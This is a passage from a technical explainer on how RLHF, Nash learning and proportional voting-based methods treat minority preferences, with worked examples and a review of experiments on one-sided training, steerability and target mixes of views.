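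The table also treats each drink as a single response. In the earlier model, 600 sentences suggest tea and 40 suggest coffee. If all 640 earn the same reward, ordinary RLHF leaves tea at 60%. Soft preference learning with a twice b raises it to 83%, and the threshold method raises it to 94%, because both methods spread probability over sentences and more sentences suggest tea. Inverse probability scaling gives each drink 50% if it counts drinks rather than sentences, much as it kept both destinations on the grid despite their unequal numbers of routes.

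Opinions are harder to count than destinations, because someone has to decide which free-text answers express the same opinion. Rare opinions are also often missing from small groups. A view that the policy expresses 1% of the time appears in about 15% of groups of 16 answers, and it gets no boost in the other 85%.

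## Nash learning and proportional voting rules

The methods so far all use rewards, which can't represent cyclic group preferences, where most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. This keeps more of what labellers reported, but whether the trained model still gives a minority's preferred answer depends on how training uses these estimates.

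### A game between two policies

Munos and colleagues set up a game in which each of two players picks a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the chance that a random person prefers that player's response. For policies π and π′, the first player's payoff is

P(π beats π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y beats y′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses, and a response compared with itself scores one half. Nash learning looks for the policy whose lowest payoff, over all possible opponents, is as high as possible. Every policy scores one half against itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. By a theorem of John von Neumann, at least one policy does guarantee one half. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

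Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery picks an election's winner at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would get more votes than it on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that the two rules are identical for a model that can produce any text up to a fixed length, if an indifferent voter counts as half a vote for each side.

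One clear advantage of win rates over rewards is that the share of people who prefer response A to response B doesn't depend on how often labellers see response C. In the earlier example, showing labellers C slightly more often was enough to change which response had the highest reward. Munos and colleagues accept that a preference model trained on limited data will still be more accurate for some pairs than for others.

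An example with three groups of people illustrates the effect on diversity. In the example, 30% of people prefer tea to coffee, 35% prefer coffee to water and 35% prefer water to tea, and each group is indifferent within the other two pairs. If indifferent people's votes are split evenly, tea beats coffee with 65% of the vote, while coffee beats water and water beats tea with 67.5% each. RLHF without a penalty would always suggest coffee, because its Borda count is slightly higher than the others, but would always suggest tea if the first group grew to just over a third of the population. The Nash policy suggests coffee 35% of the time, tea 35% and water 30%, and these shares change gradually as the population changes.

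Munos and colleagues consider this better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. It is more varied, but the percentages don't measure support. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Water gets 30% here because 30% of people care only about coffee and tea.

The mismatch is easier to see with complete rankings. Suppose 40% of people prefer coffee, then tea, then water; 35% prefer tea, then water, then coffee; and 25% prefer water, then coffee, then tea. The Nash policy suggests coffee 50% of the time, tea 20% and water 30%, even though more people rank tea first than water. A small shift in the group sizes can also change the policy abruptly. If the three groups make up 49%, 26% and 25%, the policy suggests coffee half the time. At 51%, 25% and 24%, it suggests coffee every time.

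### A bare majority still takes everything

At 51%, coffee is a Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each alternative. If there are no ties, Nash learning always gives the Condorcet winner when one exists, and mixes responses when none does. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, credit this general result to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025).

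With only two responses, one is a Condorcet winner unless they tie. Suppose 51% of people prefer coffee to tea, and a policy suggests tea with probability q. Against an opponent that always suggests coffee, this policy's win rate is 0.5 − 0.01q, which is below one half unless q is zero. A policy that always suggests coffee never has a win rate below one half, so it is the only equilibrium. The 49% who prefer tea are never offered it, just as under RLHF without a penalty.

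With three responses, Nash learning can leave more people dissatisfied. In the A, B, C example, where the pooled reward favoured B, the Nash policy always gives A, which 49% of people rank last. Dropping the reward restores majority rule, which does not protect the minority.

In practice, Munos and colleagues give both players a KL penalty for leaving the reference model. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of players who favour better options without always choosing the best. It satisfies

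π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π)/β)

This is the usual RLHF optimum with a response's win rate against the policy itself in place of its reward. For two drinks, if a share p of people prefer coffee, coffee's win rate exceeds tea's by p − 1/2, whatever the policy. So

policy odds = reference odds × exp((p − 1/2)/β)

If the reference model suggests coffee and tea equally often and labellers prefer coffee 60/40, a β of 0.1 gives a policy that suggests coffee 73% of the time, compared with 98.3% under ordinary RLHF. The same β keeps the policy closer to the reference model because win rates differ by less than rewards do. But Munos and colleagues used a β of 0.008 in their experiments, which would make tea appear about once in 270,000 responses. A β of 0.25 would nearly match the labellers' split when the vote is close, with 59.9% coffee for a 60/40 split, but would give only 83% for a 90/10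 split. Any leaning in the reference model carries over to the policy at every β.

Munos and colleagues' experiments don't show what happens to minority views, because they measured only win rates, and a model can have a high win rate while giving the same answer every time. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts by comparing each new response with one from a blend of the current policy and the reference model. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, judged the summaries in place of humans, and the best of the trained models beat an RLHF baseline in 59.8% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair test of the two methods, since each relied on a different learned model of preferences.

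### Changing the payoff

If the win rate is the wrong payoff, another function of the win rate might work better. Shi and colleagues study all games in which the first player receives Ψ(P(y beats y′)) for some function Ψ and the second player loses the same amount. The game is Nash learning when Ψ(t) = t. It is RLHF without a penalty when Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)) and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the payoff is then the difference between two rewards.

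Assuming no ties, they prove that the game always selects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2

One direction has a short proof. The first player secures at least Ψ(1/2) by always giving the Condorcet winner. If the first player sometimes gives anything else, they average less than Ψ(1/2) against an opponent who always gives the Condorcet winner. So the first player's only best policy is to give the Condorcet winner every time.

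Shi and colleagues regard this as a sign of robustness, since even a crude preference model will find the Condorcet winner if it puts every win rate on the correct side of one half. But it is bad for minorities, because a narrow majority determines the outcome as fully as a large one.

When there is no Condorcet winner, a payoff that is continuous at 1/2 guarantees a policy that mixes responses if it also satisfies Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2). If the two sides are equal for every t, the policy gives probability only to responses in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. A response outside the Smith set is excluded even if 49% of people rank it first.

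A developer who wants preference matching, with responses in the Bradley–Terry proportions π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), must therefore look for a payoff that breaks the Condorcet condition. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff will do, on these assumptions:

- The target π* gives every response a positive probability, and it must be the game's only solution for the first player.
- When both players give the same response, the payoff is a constant C.
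- When they give different responses i and j, the payoff is f(π*_i/π*_j) for a smooth function f. Under the Bradley–Terry model this ratio is the odds that i beats j, so f can be any smooth function of the win rate.
- C and f stay the same for every target and for any number of responses n.

The proof narrows down what f could be.

1. If the target is the only solution, it must earn the same average payoff against every response the opponent could give. Otherwise the first player could adjust the policy without lowering its guaranteed payoff.
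2. This must hold for every target, so it must still hold after a tiny amount of probability moves from one response to another. With five or more responses, comparing the payoffs before and after the move gives an equation for f and its derivative.
3. The solutions are f(x) = a·log x + b + c/x, for constants a, b and c.
4. With this f, the target's average payoff against response j is −a·log π*_j + [C + (n − 1)c − b]·π*_j, plus a term that is the same for every j. For this to be equal across all j, a must be zero and b must equal C + (n − 1)c.
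5. Since b can't change with n, c must be zero. Then f always equals C, every policy earns the same payoff, and the target is not the only solution.

Step 3 of the published proof omits the logarithm, the payoff that corresponds to RLHF. Step 4 rules out this payoff, so the theorem still holds.

Step 5 also shows that the result can be avoided by letting the payoff depend on n, the number of possible responses. Shi and colleagues give an example in which the payoff is n − 1 when the responses are the same and −π*_j/π*_i when they differ. For two drinks and a 60/40 target, the first player gets 1 for matching the opponent's drink, −0.67 for coffee against tea and −1.5 for tea against coffee, and the best policy is to choose coffee exactly 60% of the time. With text, however, n is unknown and extremely large.

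The theorem also covers only games without a penalty. If each player's payoff is the log-odds plus the entropy of that player's policy, with a weight of 1, the two players' problems separate under the Bradley–Terry model. Each player then maximises average reward plus entropy, and the solution is the preference-matching policy, as in the objective that Xiao and colleagues proposed. Shi and colleagues leave penalised games in general, and payoffs that are continuous but not smooth, to future work.

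### Four requirements

Kim and colleagues aim for a different kind of proportionality, based on the share of people who rank each response first. They assume that everyone has a complete ranking without ties, and ask a method to meet four requirements, or axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** If someone moves a response up their ranking, its probability must not fall.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone ranks one response above another, it must get at least as much probability.
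- **Population-proportional alignment.** Each response's probability must be at least α times its first-choice share, where α is above zero and may vary with the population. An α of 1 means exact proportionality.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** A group that misreports its preferences can raise its favourite's probability only up to a limit that depends on the group's size. Only a group that includes everyone can push its favourite to 100%.

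An old rule called random dictatorship meets all four. It draws one person at random and selects that person's first choice. However, pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to apply it.

| Method | Monotonicity | Pareto efficiency | Proportionality | Limited manipulation | Needs only pairwise data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF without a penalty | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Nash learning | no | yes | no | no | yes |
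| Random dictatorship | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kim and colleagues' method | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The manipulation problem can be severe. Kim and colleagues consider three groups of nearly equal size, each with a different favourite and evenly split on the other two options. Suppose coffee drinkers are one percentage point over a third of the population, tea drinkers one point under, and water drinkers exactly a third. Nash learning always suggests coffee. If the water drinkers all claim to prefer tea to coffee, they create a cycle, and water's probability rises from zero to 94%. Under Kim and colleagues' method, the same lie raises it from 33% to 37%.

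### Two populations with the same data

Kim and colleagues use two populations to show that first choices can't be inferred from pairwise data. In population 1, a third of people rank the drinks coffee, tea, water, a third rank them tea, coffee, water, and a third rank them water, coffee, tea. In population 2, two thirds rank them coffee, tea, water and one third rank them water, tea, coffee.

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer coffee to tea, two thirds prefer coffee to water, and two thirds prefer tea to water. Tea is the favourite of a third of population 1 but of nobody in population 2. No amount of pairwise data can distinguish the two populations, so any method that relies only on such data must give both the same policy.

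But the data do limit what the shares could be. Everyone whose favourite is tea will choose it in every comparison, so tea's first-choice share can't exceed its vote in its worst comparison. For any response y, the upper bound is

u(y) = the lowest value of P(y beats y′) over all alternatives y′

Kim and colleagues then give each response a probability proportional to its bound, π(y) = u(y)/Σu. The bounds in the example are 2/3 for coffee and 1/3 each for tea and water. They add up to 4/3, so dividing by the total gives coffee 50% and tea and water 25% each.

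Since no share exceeds its bound, every response gets at least 1/Σu of its share, which is three quarters in this example. In population 1, tea and water get 25% instead of 33%. In population 2, coffee gets 50% instead of 67%. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons, without knowing which population they came from.

The bounds are sometimes exact. With two responses, each bound is the response's share of the vote, so a 51/49 split produces a 51/49 policy. In the cycle with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the bounds equal the first-choice shares, whereas Nash learning gave 50%, 20% and 30%.

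In the worst case, the guarantee is weak. If every comparison splits people evenly, the data give no reason to favour any response. Any policy over M responses must give at least one of them a probability of 1/M or less, and half the population might rank that response first while the other half rank it last. No method can therefore guarantee every response more than 2/M of its share, which is a tenth with 20 films to choose from and practically nothing with free text.

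### Between proportions and majority rule

No method can be proportional in this sense and also always give the Condorcet winner. In a 51/49 split, always giving the Condorcet winner leaves the other response with none of its 49%. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a point in between through a sharpness setting s (which they call β, though it isn't a KL weight):

π(y) ∝ u(y) · exp(s · u(y))

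At s = 0 this is the proportional policy. As s grows, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest bound. A Condorcet winner always has the highest bound, because its bound is above one half and every other response loses to it and so has a bound below one half. The table shows the results for the example, which are the same whichever of the two populations supplied the data.

| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
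|---|---|---|---|
| First choices in population 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| First choices in population 2 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Proportional policy, s = 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| s = 5 | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| s = 10 | 97% | 2% | 2% |
| Preference matching with the best-fitting rewards | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Nash learning, or RLHF without a penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Preference matching gives water only 19%, although a third of people in both populations like it best. The method sets each drink's share using rewards estimated from all the comparisons, so the two thirds who would choose coffee or tea over water lower water's share. "Proportional" therefore means different things in the two approaches when there are more than two responses.

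### Films, colours and simulated students

Kim and colleagues first tested the method without a language model, on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from MovieLens, a film-rating dataset. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons and calculated the policies. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability under a policy by the share of people who ranked it first, and took the lowest ratio. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that someone's favourite never appears.

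RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0, while the proportional policy scored 0.49. People preferred the proportional policy's films to randomly chosen ones 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. That comparison favours RLHF by design, because a film's win rate against random films is its Borda count. The bounds averaged 0.19 per film, so they added up to 3.8, while the true shares add up to 1. The guarantee was therefore only about 0.26, and the proportional policy's score exceeded it.

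They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters. One set of comparisons came from 1,000 simulated people who ranked ten colours at random. For the other sets, GPT-4.1 wrote answers for two groups, which made up 80% and 20% of the population. The groups disagreed about whether answers should suit a primary-school pupil or a PhD student in the "expertise" test, and whether they should be friendly or unfriendly in the "style" test. The table shows win rates against the original model.

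| Measure | s = 0 | s = 0.0001 | s = 0.01 | s = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, win rate | 61.6% | 68.8% | 69.6% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| Colours, proportionality | 0.088 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise, proportionality | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style, proportionality | 0.501 | 0.420 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

Something other than s must have caused most of the fall in score in the colour results, although Kim and colleagues read them as a clear trade-off that s controls. The bounds lie between 0 and 1, so under the formula, raising s from 0 to 0.01 should change no probability by more than about 1%, yet the score fell to a fifth of its value. Even at s = 1, no colour's probability should drop by more than a factor of 2.7, but the score fell almost 300-fold. The trained models therefore can't have been close to the policies they were meant to learn.

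The scores are also low in absolute terms. A model that picked one of the ten colours at random would score at least 0.1, because no colour's share can exceed 100%. A model that gave the two groups' answers equally often would score 0.625 on expertise and style. The trained models all scored lower. The KL penalty that Kim and colleagues added during training may be one cause, because it would carry over the original model's leanings. They describe the results as initial evidence that the method can scale, and say that measuring proportionality in language models is still an open problem. They didn't train a language model with Nash learning, because it can't learn from a fixed set of comparisons.

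### Only first choices count

Kim and colleagues state that their definition of proportionality ignores everything below a person's first choice. In the max-min example, where people split 80/20 between coffee and tea, an exactly proportional policy never suggests water, which everyone found acceptable. Each person gets their least favourite drink whenever the policy suggests the other group's favourite. Kim and colleagues' policy does suggest water 17% of the time, but only because the comparisons can't rule out that a fifth of people like it best. With better data about first choices, the policy would stop suggesting water.

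First choices are also an awkward basis for free text, because the same opinion can be worded in many ways. Suppose 60% of people want coffee and 40% want tea, and the model has two wordings for coffee and one for tea. If people like the two coffee wordings equally, each has a bound of 0.5 from its comparison with the other, while tea has a bound of 0.4. The policy then suggests coffee 71% of the time instead of 60%. With ten equally good wordings for coffee, it does so 93% of the time.

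The bounds also fail when one wording is better than the rest. If 90% of people prefer a polished version of an answer to a plain one, the plain version's bound is at most 0.1, however popular the opinion it expresses. To apply the method to opinions, a developer would have to group responses by the view they express and then compare the groups. The language-model tests by Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by using ten named colours or two labelled kinds of answer. Kim and colleagues leave lower-ranked preferences to future work.

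## Training toward one side, and setting a target mix of views

Dierking and colleagues group responses by the view they express. They train models toward one side of a disagreement, measure how much of the other side remains, and propose an objective that lets the developer set how often each view should appear.

Their experiments distinguish default collapse, where the model takes one side whenever the prompt is neutral, from a loss of steerability, where it can no longer take the other side on request. A cooking assistant that suggests meat by default can still serve vegans if it changes its suggestions when someone mentions being vegan. If training has removed that ability, it keeps suggesting meat even after being told.

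### Twelve runs, each towards one side

The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions with two possible answers each. GPT-4 wrote them and research students checked them. They are based on six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to describe differences between cultures, such as individualism versus collectivism, or comfort with uncertainty versus a wish for predictability. The two answers to each question represent opposite ends of a dimension. For example, one question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

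Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model towards each end of every dimension, which makes 12 runs. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on another 1,536, which were all the questions about work and family and a third of the rest. In each main run, every label favoured the same side, so these runs show what happens to a view that training never rewards. They can't show a majority overriding a minority.

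Each test has the model choose between the two answers:

- For the default, the prompt is neutral, and the score is the share of questions on which the model finds the trained side's answer more probable.
- For steerability, the prompt tells the model to follow one side's principle without exception, and a second prompt does the same for the other side. A question counts only if the model picks the requested answer both times.
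- For recognition, the prompt describes one side's principle and asks which answer matches it. Again the model has to be right for both sides.

A model that always picks the same answer scores zero on steerability and recognition, while random guessing would score about 25%. The default score records which answer is more probable but not by how much. A model that chose the trained side 55% of the time on every question would score 100%, so a high score shows a consistent leaning but doesn't prove that the model has stopped giving the other answer.

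The table gives Llama 3.1's results on test questions, averaged over the 12 runs. The starting default averages 50% because runs towards opposite ends cancel out. The last column concerns a repair described below.

| Measure | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
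| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to choose one side every time, so a default of 100% on questions like those in training is expected. The 99% score on work and family is more informative because the model had never trained on them. The leaning also appeared when the model answered in its own words, although training used only multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.6-Luna rated those answers from 1 to 7, where 7 is full agreement with the trained side, and the average rose from 4.00 to 6.09.

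The model lost much less steerability in free text. When the prompt told it to argue for the opposite side, its average compliance rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, where 4 is neutral. The model had therefore not lost that view altogether, despite the 0.9% figure.

### Weaker penalties, stronger defaults

The RLHF runs also vary the KL weight β (Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight). The table shows the default on the trained side with unanimous labels, and how much of the model's probability went to the two answer letters.

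| KL weight β | Default on the trained side | Probability on the answer letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 90% | 41% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 36% |
| 0.005 | 96% | 29% |
| 0.002 | 86% | 41% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 41% |

The default moved further towards the trained side as the penalty weakened, until about β = 0.02. Each setting had only one run per dimension and side, so the dip at 0.002 may be due to chance. Free text showed the same trend, with the average rating rising from 4.42 at β = 0.2 to 6.16 at β = 0.001.

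With a strong penalty (β = 0.1), the models for four of the six dimensions ended on the side the untrained reference model had favoured, even when every label favoured the other side. Xiao and colleagues' analysis predicts that the policy will inherit the reference model's leaning in this way.

The percentages at strong penalties should be interpreted with caution, though. At β = 0.1, the model gave 87% of its probability to text other than the two letters, so the comparison uses only the remaining 13%. Dierking and colleagues calculated the penalty over the two letters alone, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, so it doesn't stop probability from moving to other text.

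In multiple choice, steerability fell faster when the penalty was weak. In free text, compliance ended lower with the stronger penalty (4.31 at β = 0.1) than with the weaker one (5.38 at β = 0.001), and steerability fell further the longer training went on. A stronger penalty therefore isn't a dependable way to keep a model steerable.

In the DPO runs, GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side on neutral prompts almost every time at every β from 2 down to 0.05, but its steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. Two models that look equally one-sided on a neutral prompt can therefore differ greatly in how well they serve someone who states a different view.

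### Flipping a quarter or nearly half of the labels

To weaken the signal, Dierking and colleagues repeated the RLHF runs after reversing the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. The first column of results below is the share of test questions on which the reward models scored the majority's side higher, averaged across dimensions. The other two columns give the policies' default on that side.

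| Labels flipped | Reward model prefers the majority's side | Policy default, β = 0.2 | Policy default, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 52% | 92% |
| 25% | 96% | 58% | 93% |
| 45% | 66% | 47% | 70% |

With a quarter of the labels reversed, the reward models behaved almost as if opinion had been unanimous, and the policies did too when the penalty was weak. Dierking and colleagues conclude that the reward models overestimate the majority, even with a 55/45 split.

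That is true of the number of questions the majority wins. But a Bradley–Terry model represents the size of a majority by the gap between scores, and those gaps were too small. With 25% of labels flipped, the median gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.26 across runs, which corresponds to majorities of 51% to 56%. Even unanimous labels produced gaps of only 0.08 to 0.50, or majorities of 52% to 62%. The gaps were probably small because each reward model had trained for only six or seven steps.

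Underestimating the majority's size did little to help the minority, because a weak penalty magnifies any gap in reward. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.03 multiplies the odds by e^30, or about ten trillion. The policies' 70% in the last row is close to the 66% of questions on which the reward models preferred the majority's side, as one would expect if each policy followed the higher score. The 70% therefore shouldn't be read as a more proportional outcome, since the minority's answer may win some questions outright and be almost absent from the others.

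The experiment also flipped labels on random questions rather than simulating a group of people who hold the opposite view. If 25% of a population consistently preferred collectivism, every question on that dimension would split about 75 to 25, with the same people dissenting each time. In the experiment, each question had a single label, so the data contained no disagreement on any question, and the reversals followed no pattern that a reward model could learn from the text. This is a fair test of a developer collecting one anonymous judgement per question from a divided population, which would produce much the same data. But it can't show how much a real minority loses, or whether sorting labellers into groups would help, because it contains no groups.

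### Unable to recognise the other view, or just not choosing it?

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits the requested view, or because it can tell but gives its usual answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to distinguish these two causes. Steerability and recognition fell together during training, and recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed.

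They then trained the collapsed Llama models only on recognition questions, for both sides. Steerability rose from 0.9% to 95% after a small number of updates, while the default stayed at 90%. A developer could apparently keep a chosen default and still restore access to the other view.

It is less clear that the model had forgotten what the other view calls for. Its recognition score of 11% was below the 25% expected from guessing, which means that on most questions it chose the same answer for both descriptions. This looks like a habit of giving one answer regardless of what was asked. The model could still argue for the other side in free text, which also suggests that it had not forgotten that view. Before training, steerability (88%) was higher than recognition (76%), so the model followed both instructions on at least half of the questions where it failed the recognition test.

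A replication with Pew survey questions weakens the link further. It used 719 political questions, and the two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Supervised fine-tuning lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised steerability to 66%, while the default was still at 90%.

The evidence for the repair is therefore stronger than the evidence for the explanation. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown lost recognition causes lost steerability, and that some of the gain may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. The repair also had side effects. In one of the 12 CDEval runs, the default fell to 35%, and in another, only 21% of the free-text answers were still usable.

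### Setting the proportions directly

Recognition training leaves the one-sided default in place. To change the default, Dierking and colleagues add a target distribution q to the RLHF objective, where q(v) is the share of responses that should express view v. If p(v) is the share that the policy actually gives to that view, the problem is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε

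The tolerance ε is how far the mix may stray from the target q. The developer chooses q separately from the reward, so it can come from a survey, an even split or any other source. When ε is above zero and the limit binds, the developer can replace the limit with a second penalty, −c · KL(p ‖ q), where c is a suitable weight. Because the target applies to views, having more ways to word a view gives it no advantage.

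Their first theorem describes what happens to individual responses. If y expresses view v, the best policy is

π(y) = π_RLHF(y) · p(v) / p_RLHF(v)

Here π_RLHF is the ordinary RLHF optimum, p_RLHF(v) is its share of view v, and p(v) is the new share. The target scales the probabilities of all responses that express the same view by the same factor, so it changes how often the model recommends tea but not the relative probabilities of its different tea recommendations.

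The second theorem gives the new shares:

p(v) ∝ p_RLHF(v)^(1−α) · q(v)^α, with α = c/(β + c)

The resulting shares are a weighted geometric average of the ordinary RLHF shares and the target. They equal the target when the tolerance ε is 0, and they stay at the ordinary RLHF shares when those are already within ε of the target.

Both proofs start from the earlier result that any policy's score falls short of the ordinary optimum by β · KL(π ‖ π_RLHF). That divergence splits into two parts:

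KL(π ‖ π_RLHF) = KL(p ‖ p_RLHF) + Σ_v p(v) · (divergence among the responses that express v)

The target depends only on the shares p(v), so the policy can make the second part zero by keeping RLHF's relative probabilities within each view. This gives the first theorem. The geometric average then minimises the remaining terms, β · KL(p ‖ p_RLHF) + c · KL(p ‖ q).

In the earlier case of a 60/40 split, an even reference model and β = 0.1, a model trained with ordinary RLHF suggests coffee 98.3% of the time, or at odds of 57.7 to 1. If the developer sets a target of 60% coffee (odds of 1.5 to 1) and c = 1, then α is 0.91 and the new odds are 57.7^0.09 × 1.5^0.91, or about 2.1 to 1.

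| Weight on the target, c | α | Policy suggests coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 67.6% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 60.9% |

Matching the target exactly would lower the ordinary objective by β · KL(q ‖ p_RLHF). In this example, that is 0.10, about a quarter of the reward gap between the drinks.

As the ordinary penalty's weight β approaches zero, RLHF alone gives coffee every time. With the target added and c fixed, the odds of coffee instead approach the target odds times exp(reward gap/c), which gives 69.2% coffee at c = 1 and 98.9% at c = 0.1. Every view in the target mix keeps some probability, but it can be very small when c is small.

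### Two preliminary runs

In practice, a developer can't calculate what share of a policy's responses express each view and has to estimate it from samples. Dierking and colleagues call their estimation method stance-distribution matching.

1. A language model rates how far each training question engages the chosen dimension. Only questions with a high enough rating count towards the target.
2. The policy writes eight answers to each question, and the language model places each on a seven-point scale between the two sides.
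3. A running tally of about the last 256 ratings estimates the current mix.
4. Each usable answer earns its ordinary reward plus c · [log q(s) − log p̂(s)], where s is its place on the scale and p̂ is the tally's estimate. A KL penalty still applies.

Say the target for the strongest position on one side is 25% of answers. If 5% of recent answers took that position, a new answer that takes it gets a bonus of log 5, or about 1.6, at c = 1. If half of recent answers took it, the new answer gets a penalty of about 0.7.

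The theorems treat each prompt separately, whereas the tally pools all the questions on a dimension. A model could therefore satisfy the tally by siding with authority on every question about school and with equality on every question about work. Dierking and colleagues defend pooling because a target for each prompt would make the model change its position when asked the same question twice. They think it matters more that views appear in the right proportions across different questions, though people who asked such a model only about work would still see only one side.

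They tested the method in two runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each run, they rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target mix of views on another.

| Rewarded side | Default on the rewarded side | Dimension with a target | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 43% to 97% | Acceptance of authority | 0.58 to 0.24 |
| Indulgence | 82% to 91% | Individualism | 1.12 to 0.67 |

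Both mixes moved closer to their targets while the rewarded side gained. In the second run, most of the improvement came from a fall in neutral answers from 24% to 14%. Dierking and colleagues compare the trained policies with the starting model but report no run on the same questions with the reward alone, so we can't tell how much of the change the target caused. They used the same language model to supply the ratings for training and evaluation. They also didn't test whether the method preserves steerability.

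The researchers set the targets themselves rather than taking them from a survey. They gave half of the weight to each side and none to answers in the middle of the scale. Under the rating instructions, an answer that takes both sides seriously belongs in the middle, so the training penalised the kind of balanced answer that many people would want from an assistant.

### What should the target be?

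Training a model to match a population's mix of views makes most sense when the purpose is to get that spread of answers. Sorensen and colleagues mention simulating a population and testing survey questions before a real poll. They ask whose distribution a general assistant like ChatGPT would match, but leave the question open. They also warn that random variation is unwelcome where a company needs tight control, as in customer support.

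One way to settle whose views count is to choose a jury, a group whose members' preferences developers model separately. It could represent a country, or give extra weight to people who suffer more harassment. The target is still uncertain because, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out, developers have to estimate it from a sample. If 51% of 1,000 randomly chosen people prefer coffee, the figure for the whole population could easily be 48%. If a model gives each answer in proportion to its support, a three-point error in the poll changes how often it gives each answer by only three points, but a model that always follows the majority could end up always giving the minority's answer.

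The objection to proportional answers is that a random draw often gives a person the wrong one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of people prefer direct responses and 40% prefer careful caveats. A model that is always direct suits 60% of people, while a random draw in those proportions suits only 52%. A model given each person's preference could suit everyone. Gârbacea uses the example to argue against averaged rewards, but it also counts against random draws.

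The proportional side can reply that a model often doesn't know who is asking. A new user's first message may reveal nothing about their views, so the model still needs a default. Gârbacea answers that a system unsure of someone's preference can ask. That works for how long an explanation should be, but it would be odd for an assistant to ask people's position on abortion before discussing it.

Others object that personalisation is dangerous because a system that learns what someone values also learns how to manipulate them, can infer their health or politics from innocent-looking choices, and may only ever confirm what they already believe. Gârbacea takes these risks seriously but replies that imposing the majority's norms on everyone also influences them. She proposes that models adapt tone, detail and format freely, but adapt on value-laden topics only with transparency, user control and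 safeguards against reinforcing bias. Facts and safety information should be the same for everyone. Her support for personalisation is therefore most hedged on moral and political questions, where losing a minority's view matters most.

For those questions, giving several views in one reply means that users don't have to reveal their politics or risk getting only the other side's answer by chance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* does this with a single small model, which suggests that it needn't take much compute. An earlier system needed several community-specific models and another to summarise their outputs.

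The main objection is false balance, since a list of views can make a fringe position look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models have difficulty doing so. If models could do this, a reply could tell the user that opinion splits 60 to 40 instead of giving one answer drawn at random. But people tend to prefer assertive answers, so ordinary RLHF may discourage such replies. Balanced replies could also narrow the range of views users express, if reading them leads users to write more neutrally. Gârbacea cites research in which prolonged use of language models led to almost 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions, which she treats as a loss of diversity.

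OpenAI's published rules are closer to a balanced default with steerability than to proportional answers. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should behave and uses a chain of command to settle which instructions take priority. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi summarizes the February 2025 version and lists two relevant rules, to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. As worded, neither requires a model to express views as often as people hold them. OpenAI has since revised the document, but neither rule appears among the changes listed for the 18 August update in its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

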